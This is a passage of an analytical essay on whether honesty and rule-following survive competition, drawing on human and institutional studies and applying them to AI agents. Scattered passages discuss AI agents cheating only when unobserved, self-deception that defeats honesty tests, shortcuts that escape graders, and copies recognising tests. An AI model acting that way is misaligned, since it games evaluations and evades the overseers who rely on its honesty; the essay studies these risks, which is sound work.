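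Repeated dealing reduces this advantage. Suppose the supplier will never again trust an agent that cheats. If the chance of a further deal is always 65%, paying every time is worth 7/(1 − 0.65) = 20 on average, the same as cheating once. Above 65%, even a selfish agent will pay. Repeated dealing therefore removes much of the disadvantage of honesty, but it gives honest agents little advantage over selfish ones with good foresight. Honest agents gain most from deals that are rare, large or final, where selfish agents would cheat.

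Honest agents gain from their honesty only if others can recognize it. Suppose suppliers trust an honest agent 90% of the time, and it gains an average of 6.3 from each supplier it approaches. A dishonest agent gains 4 if suppliers trust it 20% of the time and 8 if they trust it 40% of the time. In the second case, dishonest agents will spread, but they won't take over completely. Once honest agents make up less than about 60% of the population, suppliers lose by trusting agents that seem honest, because too many of them are cheats.

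Sonderegger (2013) and a co-author found a similar mixture in an evolutionary model of trade, in which trustworthy people and opportunists can stably coexist. The trustworthy people tend to assume that others are like them, so they are less afraid to trade. The gains from the extra trade sometimes make up for what they lose by being trustworthy.

*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) objects that emotions can't work as commitments in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by cheating, whatever the other does. It accepts that they can work in an assurance game, where each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. An agent that dislikes cheating enough will treat a prisoner's dilemma like an assurance game. But an agent that only appears to dislike cheating would earn even more, so Frank's argument depends on how hard it is to fake that dislike.

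Costly signals are one way to tell honest agents from liars. Quillien (2020), writing about commitment in relationships, explains that a cost can make a signal reliable if sending it benefits honest agents more than liars. For example, an agent that intends to deal with a supplier for ten years can afford to spend more on winning its trust than one that plans to cheat on the first order. There is also evidence that people can read each other's intentions to some extent. Sparks and colleagues (2016) confirmed that people can predict each other's choices in a prisoner's dilemma after a brief meeting.

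Artificial agents might be easier to read than people, because developers can inspect a model's internal workings and test identical copies of it in many situations. But Hendrycks warns that selection may favour agents that deceive themselves. If an agent sincerely believed that its dangerous plan was safe, a test for honesty wouldn't reveal the danger.

Being trusted is also useful only when the other party has something to offer. Hendrycks points out that people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens. AI agents might likewise have good reason to be trustworthy with one another, but little reason to be trustworthy with us if they became far more capable than people. Frank's argument is therefore more reassuring about the near future than about a time when people have little left to trade.

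### Enforcement and defence

When trust doesn't make up for an honest agent's disadvantage, rules can make up for some of it. Suppose an agent that breaks the rules grows by 6% a year but has a 10% chance each year of losing a tenth of its resources as a penalty. Its long-run growth falls to about 4.9% a year, slightly below the honest agent's 5%. Sonderegger and a co-author also conclude that better institutions may help trustworthiness spread by leaving less room for opportunism.

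An agent that breaks the rules only when nobody is watching is harder to deter. If it reduces its chance of a penalty to 2% without missing many opportunities, it grows by about 5.8%. So even when enforcement favours honest agents over reckless ones, it can still favour careful cheats over both. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argues that societies have punished aggression and deception for thousands of generations without eliminating them, partly because people with such tendencies hide them when punishment is likely.

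Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that an agent whose own interests favour cooperating in 95% of situations won't necessarily cooperate in the other 5%. This is right about what the agent values, but enforcement can still greatly reduce what it gains by breaking the rules. If breaking them benefited the agent in only 5% of situations, the gap in growth might shrink from one percentage point to a twentieth of a point. The freer agent's lead after 1,000 years would then be a factor of about 1.6 instead of 13,000. The danger is that the remaining situations might include a chance to seize power, which could matter more than any difference in growth.

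Christiano notes that a large majority can stop a minority from doing harm without copying its methods. If honest agents begin with 99% of all resources and grow by 5% a year while the others grow by 6%, the others need about 485 years to catch up. That leaves plenty of time to act, provided that the honest agents notice the problem and are willing to use force. Their conduct preferences must therefore allow enforcement, so they can refuse to attack first but can't refuse all use of force.

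Limited agents also do better when defence is easier than attack. If an attacker needs three times the defender's resources to win, and both agents start with equal resources, the freer agent would need about 116 years to build that lead. If both run out of room to grow before then, the limited agent can keep what it has indefinitely. If attack is easier than defence, the limited agent may have to devote much of its resources to weapons just to survive, and an agent that enjoys building weapons won't want to negotiate.

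One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence would have the advantage in conflicts over space. The commenter therefore estimated that leaving locust-like agents alone would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. Nobody has fought such a war, so the 80% is little more than a guess.

Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least by agents with locust-like values. He worries that the restraints could lead to totalitarian rule or stagnation. Preventing certain agents from ever becoming powerful means watching for them everywhere, which gives the watchers a great deal of power.

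### Acting effectively and caring only about outcomes

Competition selects for behaviour, whatever the agent's reasons for it. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps an agent spread at others' expense, and says the agent need not intend this. Male lions, for example, kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. This spreads the lions' genes, though the lions have no goals about genes. So even if Hendrycks is right about which behaviour will spread, it doesn't follow that the agents will have pure outcome goals.

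A preference about conduct can survive competition if it doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage, and it can spread if it helps the agent compete. For example, an agent that loves haggling for its own sake might get better prices than one that haggles only when it calculates that it should.

An agent can also lose influence by pursuing an outcome goal. Suppose one agent wants patients to have insulin and gives its vials away, while another sells its vials and buys a second warehouse. The first agent could copy the second for now and give everything away later, as in Christiano's argument, but this works only if its goal can be delayed, and patients who need insulin this week can't wait. If competition favours any outcome goals, it favours long-range ones over those that require spending resources now.

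The agent that does the work also need not be the one whose values direct it. Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' concern for their children directs it. People might similarly direct AI agents that are far better than they are at making money or defending territory, so competition for effective workers need not produce workers with far-reaching goals of their own. But if the parents forbid the guard to carry a weapon, an armed intruder has an advantage. Limits on conduct can therefore reduce influence, whether they come from the agent or from the people it works for.

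Hendrycks proposes giving AI agents an artificial conscience, a separate module that screens out immoral actions before the agent chooses. By his own argument, an agent with this module would tend to lose to one without it. He accepts that such internal safeguards need external ones to support them. An artificial conscience would be much easier to keep if every competitor had to have one, or if enough customers preferred agents with one.

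## What evidence from individual people shows

An 18-year-old can decide to become a doctor, sign up for a chemistry class, and work towards that goal for the next 15 years. Plenty of people do this without forging exam results or sabotaging their classmates, even when they could get away with it. They show that long-range planning and preferences about conduct can exist in the same agent, at least at human levels of capability.

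Byrnes still expects future AI to be ruthless, so he has to explain why people aren't. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he proposes that the human brain has a built-in "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when others approve of them or when they imagine that approval. On this account, the future doctor endures chemistry because of pride in the plan, which starts on the first day, rather than for a reward 15 years away. The reward responds to a person's thoughts as well as their behaviour, so people can be ashamed of a plan that nobody else knows about.

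Current language models show some of the same tendencies, which Byrnes attributes to their imitation of people. He expects agents built mainly by reinforcement learning to lack them unless programmers deliberately add something similar. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, but he makes a fair point that the human example shows only that the combination is possible, not that ordinary AI training will produce it.

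The example also provides little evidence about stability under strong pressure, because people can't edit their own brains, copy themselves, or compare a million plans. Byrnes thinks that even an AI with Approval Reward might change more on reflection than people do, because it would have more ways to modify itself. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* adds that unfamiliar motives make it harder to ensure that an AI will behave well in situations unlike its training. Experiments on people can test only mild pressure, but they do show how people sometimes come to abandon their scruples.

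### Markets and competition

When someone behaves worse under pressure, their commitment to a rule may have weakened, or they may be as committed as before but have found a reason to think the rule doesn't apply this time.

The best-known experiment on this subject is Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013). Participants could take money or save a laboratory mouse that would otherwise be killed. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46% took €10 and let the mouse be killed. In a market version, a buyer and a seller bargained for ten rounds over how to split €20, and if they agreed, a mouse was killed. Of the 36 sellers, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less.

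Falk and Szech concluded that markets tend to lower moral values. Legal Planet's *On our reading list market framing and morality* (2013) objected that talk of eroding morals implies a lasting change, which the experiment couldn't show. It accepted that bargaining might weaken the check moral intuitions place on a decision.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, found a more basic problem, which was that the people who decided alone had chosen once, whereas the sellers had ten rounds. They separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition in a study with 666 participants in Zurich, who could take up to 20 francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table gives the share willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

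| Setting | One round | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41% | 69% | 57% |
| Two people bargain | 42% | 75% | 57% |

Bargaining made no significant difference once the number of rounds was the same. Repetition did make a difference, partly because Falk and Szech had classified each seller by their lowest price, so a single lapse in ten rounds determined the classification. But median prices also fell with repetition.

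People's standards do not seem to have worn away. Among those who decided without bargaining, 41 of 98 named the same price in all ten rounds, and they were no more willing to give up the donation than people who chose once. The other 57 moved back and forth. In their worst round, 89% of them would give up the donation for 10 francs or less, compared with 42% in their best round. The group's average didn't drift downwards over the ten rounds either. Bartling and colleagues tentatively suggest that a generous choice in one round gave people licence to be selfish in another, which would mean that they kept their commitment but applied it inconsistently.

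*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) later studied competition much more broadly. Forty-five research teams each designed an online experiment, and the organizers randomly assigned 18,123 participants among the experiments. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competitive version they earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed at a tedious task for a £10 prize and then decided how much of a separate 50 pence to give to charity.

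On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). This means the average person in the competitive condition behaved worse than about 53% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected if competition had no effect. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect. Results also varied so much that a single new design could plausibly find anything from a moderate harm to a modest benefit.

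In 19 of the 45 designs, bad behaviour couldn't help anyone win. If people still behaved worse under competition in those designs, that would be better evidence of a change in what they cared about. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between these designs and the rest, but they had limited statistical power to detect one. The study gives little support to the idea that brief competition destroys people's scruples, but it can't be used to predict the effect of twenty years in a cut-throat industry.

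### Finding an excuse

Excuses have a much larger effect than competition. In a 2007 experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang, people chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each. Only 27% took the $6. Other participants saw only their own earnings from each option. The $6 option could be worse for the stranger or better for both, and participants could click a button to find out at no cost. When it was worse for the stranger, 63% took the $6.

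The original comparison involved only 35 people, but Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated it with 222 people and replaced the stranger with a children's hospital. The share who chose selfishly rose from 17% when participants knew what the hospital would gain to 55% when they could avoid knowing. Each participant faced both versions, so the gap can't be due to one group having weaker morals than the other. Many people gave up a dollar for the hospital in the first version but kept it in the second.

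People can also adjust their beliefs. In another experiment that Ahumada and colleagues repeated, participants could take tokens from a partner who might have accepted a side payment at their joint expense. Some could take up to eight tokens and others only two. In the original study, those who could take eight were 32.5 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the payment. The gap was 22.5 points in the replication, with weaker statistical support. Apparently, these people still thought they needed a justification for taking the tokens, so they convinced themselves that their partner had accepted the payment.

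Ignorance is the best-studied excuse. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined data from 6,531 participants and found that 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. When people could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, report that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. In one experiment, that share fell sharply when people had to opt out of seeing the information instead of opting in. Some participants were probably inattentive, but people are more likely to look at the information when ignorance wouldn't serve as an excuse.

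In all these cases, it is clearer that people applied their commitment less than that they held it less strongly. This is only partly reassuring. A stranger who gets $1 is no better off if the person who chose that amount still values fairness, and a very capable agent could presumably think of far more excuses than a student in a laboratory.

### Honesty and obedience in private

Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, come closer to measuring the strength of the commitment. They asked 2,568 students in 23 countries to roll a die twice in private and report the first roll. Students earned one unit of money per point for rolls of one to five, but nothing for a six. The researchers couldn't tell whether a particular student had lied, but they could estimate how many in a group had. A fair die shows a six about 17% of the time,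 so if only 8% of a group reports one, roughly half the group was probably honest.

Reports would average 2.5 units if everyone were honest, 5 if everyone lied as much as possible, and 3.47 if everyone reported the better of their two rolls, which bends the rule without inventing a number. Students averaged 3.17 in countries with relatively little corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, and 3.53 in the others. The estimated share of fully honest people ranged from 4% to 87% across countries and was lower where rule-breaking was common. The share who lied as much as possible averaged 16% and was not clearly related to rule-breaking in the country.

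Everyone could use the second roll as an excuse, so the difference between countries suggests that the commitment itself was weaker in some places. But the comparison is between different people, so it doesn't show that anyone started out honest and became less so.

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested a rule that served no purpose. Participants moved a circle across a screen with a red traffic light in its path, losing money every second. The instructions told them to wait for green, but nobody would punish them for going through on red, and doing so would harm no one. In the basic versions of the experiment, between 55% and 70% waited, which cost them about half of what they could have earned. The full series of experiments had 14,034 participants.

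Much of this obedience depended on what other people did. Among participants who saw nobody else on a second attempt at the task, 77% waited, compared with 55% of those who watched six others break the rule. When participants then did the task alone again, those who had seen more violations were still somewhat more likely to break the rule, so their willingness to obey had changed at least briefly. In separate tests, Gächter and colleagues estimated that about 27% would follow the rule whatever others did or thought.

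The tendency to follow rules seems to carry over to other tasks, though some of the result may come from participants obeying the experimenters rather than respecting the rule. In *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, 65 people rolled dice about a week after a task that measured how closely they followed a costly rule. Those who had followed it more closely reported lower rolls, with a modest correlation of −0.29.

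### Refusing to trade

Some commitments seem to rule out even thinking about a trade. In 2000, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could either save a boy's life or save the hospital a million dollars. People thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to choose the boy than of one who chose him quickly. When the choice was between two boys, people thought better of an administrator who took a long time. Such social pressure could help keep a rule stable by discouraging people from reconsidering it.

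Such refusals are less absolute than they sound. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who called a value untouchable would often accept a small or unlikely violation of it for a large enough benefit. The experiment may have revealed limits that these people's commitments already had, rather than weakening the commitments.

People can also be rewarded for following strict rules. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported in 2016 that people trusted someone more, and gave them more money in a trust game, if that person refused to push a man off a footbridge to save five others from a trolley. A 2021 study led by Everett covered about 24,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants trusted leaders less if they would sacrifice some people to save more, but trusted them more if they would give equal weight to people in other countries.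 Participants seem to have objected to harmful means rather than to concern for results.

This fits Frank's argument that having scruples can help a person attract partners. It shows why someone might benefit from keeping a rule, or from appearing to keep it, but doesn't measure whether anyone's commitment lasted.

### Whether reflection wears rules down

Many philosophers evidently keep some rules about conduct even after years of careful argument. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56% said that one shouldn't push a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below, and 22% said that one should. Most would divert a trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, so they do count lives, but many seem to have a rule against using one person in this way to save others.

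This is good evidence that reflection needn't remove such rules, though philosophers may not be typical of people who reflect. Their answers also don't come purely from reflection. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which philosophers read such dilemmas affected their judgements, even when the researchers encouraged them to think carefully.

Training in consequentialist reasoning is harder to study, because people choose their training. In a 1993 paper by Frank and two co-authors, economics students cheated their partners in a prisoner's dilemma about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. However, selfish people may be more likely to study economics, and its standard models are about self-interest, not the best result for everyone. Byrnes gives an example closer to consequentialist reasoning, that of people who take a highly paid job purely to give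 the money away. He says most outsiders would assume this plan was a lie, and he thinks it became more common because a community formed that admires it. If he's right, even people who reason explicitly about consequences rely on approval to act on their conclusions.

Experiments that limit deliberation have had mixed results. In 2011, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig found that people in a hurry were more likely to refuse to sacrifice one person for several in some dilemmas, which suggested that people given time to think favour results over rules. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues then tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that neither time pressure nor a distracting mental task affected their answers. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys found that most people who ended up choosing the sacrifice had already chosen it in their first, hurried answer. A few extra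 seconds of thought therefore seem to have little effect on whether people follow moral rules, though none of these experiments can show what would happen to an agent that examined its values for the equivalent of centuries.

### Rules as policies in disguise

Some people doubt that human rules are preferences about conduct. On this view, a person's rule against lying is a policy for getting good results. They follow it because lying usually turns out badly and because they know they are poor at spotting the exceptions.

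Suppose a nurse sometimes thinks a comforting lie would help a patient, and she's right 60% of the time. A lie that helps does 1 unit of good, and one that doesn't does 3 units of harm. Lying whenever it seemed helpful would do 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 units of good on average, so she does better by never lying. But if she were right more than 75% of the time, she would do better by lying whenever it seemed helpful.

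This matters for the argument from human existence because, if most human rules are policies of this kind, an agent with the same values and much better judgement would have reason to drop them. Better judgement alone would not give it that reason if people also mind deceiving someone.

The traffic-light experiment seems to favour the second reading, since following the rule did no good. But someone may obey rules because doing so usually has good results, and not recalculate for a small sum of money. The excuse experiments don't settle the question either. A person who cared only about results for other people would want to know what those results were, so avoiding the information looks more like protecting a self-image than following a good policy. It doesn't look much like sincere concern about one's conduct either.

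A sharper test would remove every bad result and see whether people still object. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues tried this with a story about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, without harming anyone. Many people still called it wrong and struggled to say why. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants didn't believe the act was harmless, so concern about results could still explain their answers.

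To distinguish the two readings, we would have to give the nurse an adviser she had good reason to trust completely, perhaps because its predictions had been right thousands of times. The adviser would tell her that a certain lie would help and that nobody would ever find out. She would then lie if her rule was only a policy, but she would hesitate if she also minded deceiving her patient.

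## What evidence from institutions shows

A hospital that doubted its nurses' judgement could forbid all comforting lies and discipline anyone who told one. That would be a procedural commitment, which is a commitment to reach results only by certain steps, even when another step would work better in a particular case. Courts make one when they promise every defendant due process, central banks when they promise to follow a rule for inflation, and scientists when they agree to use methods that rarely lead them to mistake chance for a discovery.

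Institutions last much longer than experiments on individuals. Their commitments can erode either because staff stop following a rule that is still in force or because the institution changes the rule.

### Where the procedure gave way

In 1996, Chicago's public schools began attaching consequences to a standardized test. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils reached national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. Pupils in some grades also had to reach a minimum score to move up a year. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for classes where scores jumped one year and stalled the next, and where pupils gave improbably similar answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, for example by changing pupils' answers.

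Their strictest measure flagged 1.1% of class tests on average. In classes one standard deviation below the average, the threat of probation raised that rate by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule by about 0.65. Stronger classes, which were at little risk from either policy, showed no significant change.

In 2002 the school system retested more than 100 classes under conditions that prevented cheating. The classes that Jacob and Levitt most suspected of cheating had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, about twice the average, but their gain fell to 12.6 on the retest. Classes with large gains and no suspicious answers kept their gains. This is strong evidence that the method detects cheating, though it misses much of it. In simulations where a teacher corrected six answers for half the class, the method caught fewer than 60% of cases.

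The American bank Wells Fargo had a written principle that selling should start with what the customer needs. It also gave branch staff sales targets that generally rose every year. Staff opened as many as 2.1 million accounts without customers' authorization, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion* (2020) describes staff forging signatures and altering customers' contact details to keep customers from finding out. Top managers in the retail division knew about such practices as early as 2002.

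Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, blames the misconduct on sales targets and the pressure to meet them. As targets became harder to meet, the share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. It rose above 95% by 2016, after the bank had slowed the growth of its targets and begun looking harder for abuse. This recovery suggests that much of the misconduct came from pressure rather than a lasting change in what the staff valued, though closer oversight may explain some of the recovery.

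The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for these violations but kept its sales targets until 2016, so it continued to reward employees whose violations it didn't catch. Penalizing detected shortcuts while still rewarding results similarly benefits an agent that takes shortcuts only when the grader would miss them.

### Worse methods without any cheating

In Chicago and at Wells Fargo, people knowingly broke rules. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, show how a procedure can decay even if everyone is honest. Their model has 100 laboratories and works as follows:

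1. Each laboratory puts a certain effort *e*, from 1 to 100, into being careful. Careful work is slow, so its chance of starting a study in any period is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.
2. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory confirms a true hypothesis with probability *W* and wrongly confirms a false one with probability *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).
3. Journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones.
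4. After each period, one of the older laboratories closes. A new one copies the methods of the most successful laboratory in a random sample of ten, occasionally with a small random change.

If *W* is 0.8, these formulas give the following averages over 100 periods for a laboratory that tests only new hypotheses.

| Effort | Studies started | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that are false |
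|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 76.5 | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 100 | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

In simulations that ran for a million periods, laboratories' effort started at 75 and fell steadily. A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes about two and a half times as much, so more new laboratories copy it. Careless methods spread because they produce more papers, even though nobody in the model cheats or responds to incentives.

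Replicating other laboratories' work doesn't stop the decline. In one version of the model, a laboratory loses 100 times the value of a new finding whenever someone fails to replicate its work. Even if half of all studies are replications, effort still falls to very low levels, only more slowly. Smaldino and McElreath explain this with a simpler version in which laboratories don't copy each other. With enough replication, careful laboratories do better on average, but the best records still belong to careless ones that happened to escape detection, and the average matters less when newcomers copy the top performers.

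The real-world evidence is weaker than the model. In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned that most psychology studies were too small to detect the effects they were looking for. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research published between 1960 and 2011 and found that the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no improvement over time. This shows that decades of warnings didn't work, but it doesn't show that methods got worse. The model also rewards little besides publishing, whereas real careers depend partly on the quality of a scientist's work and what colleagues think of them.

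Changing what gets rewarded may help. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) models funders who choose at random among proposals that pass a check on rigour. In the model, this reduced false discoveries even though laboratories still benefited from publishing more, because those with careless methods couldn't get funding. A lottery without the check didn't stop the decline in rigour.

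### When a penalty becomes a price

Punishing breaches can also backfire. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then less than $3, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. They dropped it twelve weeks later.

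| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A popular interpretation is that the fine replaced a norm with a price, so parents who had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a teacher's kindness now felt they were buying a service. The other explanation is that parents had feared some unknown punishment and then learned that the worst the centre would do was charge them 10 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini couldn't rule out either one. If the second is right, the parents may never have cared about the norm for its own sake.

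Fines don't always make parents late more often. When a French city later fined late parents, it didn't see the same increase. Its fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and it could exclude a child as a last resort. People who answered an online survey about a similar situation also said that a fine would make them late less often. Small fixed penalties seem to carry the most risk. Like a fine, the insulin agent's 100-point penalty for lying can be outweighed by what the agent gains from lying.

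### Why an optimizer might want a rule

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a wise policymaker can do worse with discretion than under a rule when other people anticipate the policymaker's choices. Until then, as Fischer (1988) notes, discretion had seemed at least as good, because a policymaker with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a rule would have required.

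"Rules Rather than Discretion" gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, the government's best choice is to build expensive dams to protect them. People know this, so they build the houses. If the government could commit to never building dams, people would stay away, and it would need neither dams nor rescues.

Their main example is inflation. They assume that unemployment is

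*u* = *u*\* + λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*),

where *u*\* is its natural rate, *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, and λ is a positive constant. Surprise inflation therefore reduces unemployment, but expected inflation doesn't. To put numbers on this, let *u*\* be 5%, let λ be 1, and let the harm to society be *x*² + 4*u*.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
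| 0% | 0% | 5% | 20 |
| 0% | 2% | 3% | 16 |
| 2% | 0% | 7% | 28 |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 24 |

Inflation of 2% does less harm than 0% whatever people expect, so a policymaker who makes the best choice each year will choose 2%. People can work this out, so they expect 2%, and the harm is 24. If the policymaker had to keep inflation at 0%, the harm would be only 20.

The free policymaker isn't selfish or short-sighted. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even when all households are identical and nobody's interests conflict. The background paper for Kydland and Prescott's 2004 Nobel Prize treats it as a problem of time consistency, because the best plan at the start is no longer the best choice later.

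So an agent that cares only about outcomes can do worse, by its own standard, than one that follows a rule. Frank's honest trader has the same advantage over a selfish one, and in both cases the advantage depends on others being able to predict what the agent will do. But once people expect 0%, the policymaker can reduce the harm from 20 to 16 by breaking the rule. An agent with only outcome goals therefore has a reason to adopt the rule and then a reason to abandon it, so something other than those goals has to keep the agent following it.

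Governments have tried to solve this by giving the decision to someone else. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example, a banker who cared only about inflation would choose 0%, and society would be better off by its own standard because the banker didn't share it. But Rogoff's banker has a different outcome goal rather than a conduct preference. A banker who disliked inflation too much would respond too little to a recession.

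### Where the procedure held

Evidence from central banks fits this theory fairly well. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation between 1955 and 1988, without clearly higher unemployment or slower growth. Adam Posen replied that a strong financial industry might cause both the independence and the low inflation. Legal independence also has little effect if a government can replace a central banker who displeases it. Turkey's president dismissed three central-bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and annual inflation passed 80% in 2022.

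American courts have kept a rule whose drawback is easier to see. Since 1914 in federal cases and 1961 in state cases, they have generally refused to consider evidence that the police obtained through an unlawful search, even when it would prove the defendant guilty. Thomas Davies estimated in 1983 that the rule prevented prosecution or conviction in between 0.6% and 2.35% of felony arrests. The Supreme Court cited his figures in 1984 and kept the rule.

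The exclusionary rule keeps illegally obtained evidence out of criminal trials in the United States. The Supreme Court justifies it mainly as a way to deter unlawful searches, and has weighed that benefit against the lost convictions. It created an exception for police who reasonably rely on a warrant that turns out to be invalid. The rule has therefore survived for decades partly as a policy for getting results, and judges have narrowed it where they thought it deterred too little to justify losing convictions.

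Officials sometimes become more attached to a procedure than its purpose justifies. In 1940, the sociologist Robert Merton called this a displacement of goals, in which a rule that began as a means becomes an end. One of his examples was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with an American expedition. Officials refused him citizenship because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence in the United States.

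Merton thought that bureaucratic careers lead officials to value rules for their own sake. An official who makes a sensible exception gains little and risks a reprimand, while one who follows the rule is safe and can expect regular promotion. Selection then favours conduct over results. But Merton offered examples rather than measurements, and some of these officials may have followed the rules because they feared blame. Similarly, an AI that has learned to take steps its overseer approves of may not value those steps for their own sake.

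### What separates the two groups

| Procedure | Can outsiders see a breach? | Who enforces it? | Does the measured result include what the procedure protects? | Who gains from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest testing in Chicago | Rarely | The school system | No, since altered answers raise scores | Teachers and schools |
| Selling only what customers need | Sometimes, but staff hid it | Managers who needed the sales | No, since unwanted accounts count as sales | Staff and managers |
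| Careful research methods | Rarely | Reviewers and other scientists | Partly | The researcher |
| Keeping inflation low | Yes, within months | The central bank, if the government lets it | Largely | Often the government |
| Excluding unlawful evidence | Often, because defence lawyers look for it | Judges | No, since convictions don't measure privacy | Police and prosecutors |

The example of the courts suggests that a procedure can last even when the usual measure of success doesn't include what the procedure protects. A judge gains little by admitting unlawfully obtained evidence, and the defendant has a strong reason to object. At Wells Fargo, by contrast, the managers who should have stopped the abuse needed the sales it produced.

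Visibility alone can make a large difference. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large, publicly funded American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Researchers running the later trials had to register in advance what they planned to measure, so they couldn't quietly switch to whichever result looked best. Other changes over the period may also have contributed.

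These comparisons involve only a few well-known cases, and surviving institutions are a biased sample. Suppose 100 firms start with strict rules. Over twenty years, 40 drop them, 30 keep them and fail, and 30 keep them and survive. Someone who studied only the strict firms still in business would find 30 successes and no failures, although half of the firms that kept their rules failed. There is also a bias in the other direction, because investigators are more likely to examine a scandal than decades of quiet compliance.

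### How far the comparison reaches

The research model applies to AI in one important respect, since selection for a measured result can weaken a procedure without anyone intending it. But ordinary training selects somewhat differently. Suppose a shortcut usually earns 1 point but has a 1% chance of earning −100 instead, while honest work averages 0.7. The shortcut averages −0.01, so training that adjusts a system according to average reward will discourage it, if each update gives the rare penalty its full weight.

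Suppose that developers run many systems on 50 tasks each and keep the one with the highest score. A system that always takes the shortcut has a 61% chance of avoiding every penalty and scoring 50 points, while an honest one averages 35. The winner will probably be a system that cheated and was never penalized, as in the research model. Developers who train several versions of a model and release the one with the best test scores add some selection of this kind.

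Training also changes a system's dispositions directly, whereas a bank can dismiss a clerk or change the clerk's incentives. Training could remove a scruple without the system deciding to give it up, or strengthen one that would have been too weak to survive in a competitive office.

Copying makes an AI workforce more uniform than a human one. Most classrooms in Chicago showed no sign of serious cheating, and some regional managers at Wells Fargo challenged the targets. But if a thousand copies of one model run a bank's branches, a situation that leads one copy to open a false account will probably lead most of the others to do the same. Because of this uniformity, developers can learn how the copies are likely to behave by testing one in the situation beforehand, much as Chicago retested its classes, although this works less well if the copy can recognize a test.

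Institutions can rewrite their own rules, so they are a better model of a self-modifying AI than individual people. But institutions usually need agreement from people who don't all want the same thing. Amending the American constitution, for example, takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. An AI that could edit its own preferences would face no such obstacle unless people built one. It might also be better than a government at binding itself, which would help it keep promises but also make credible threats.

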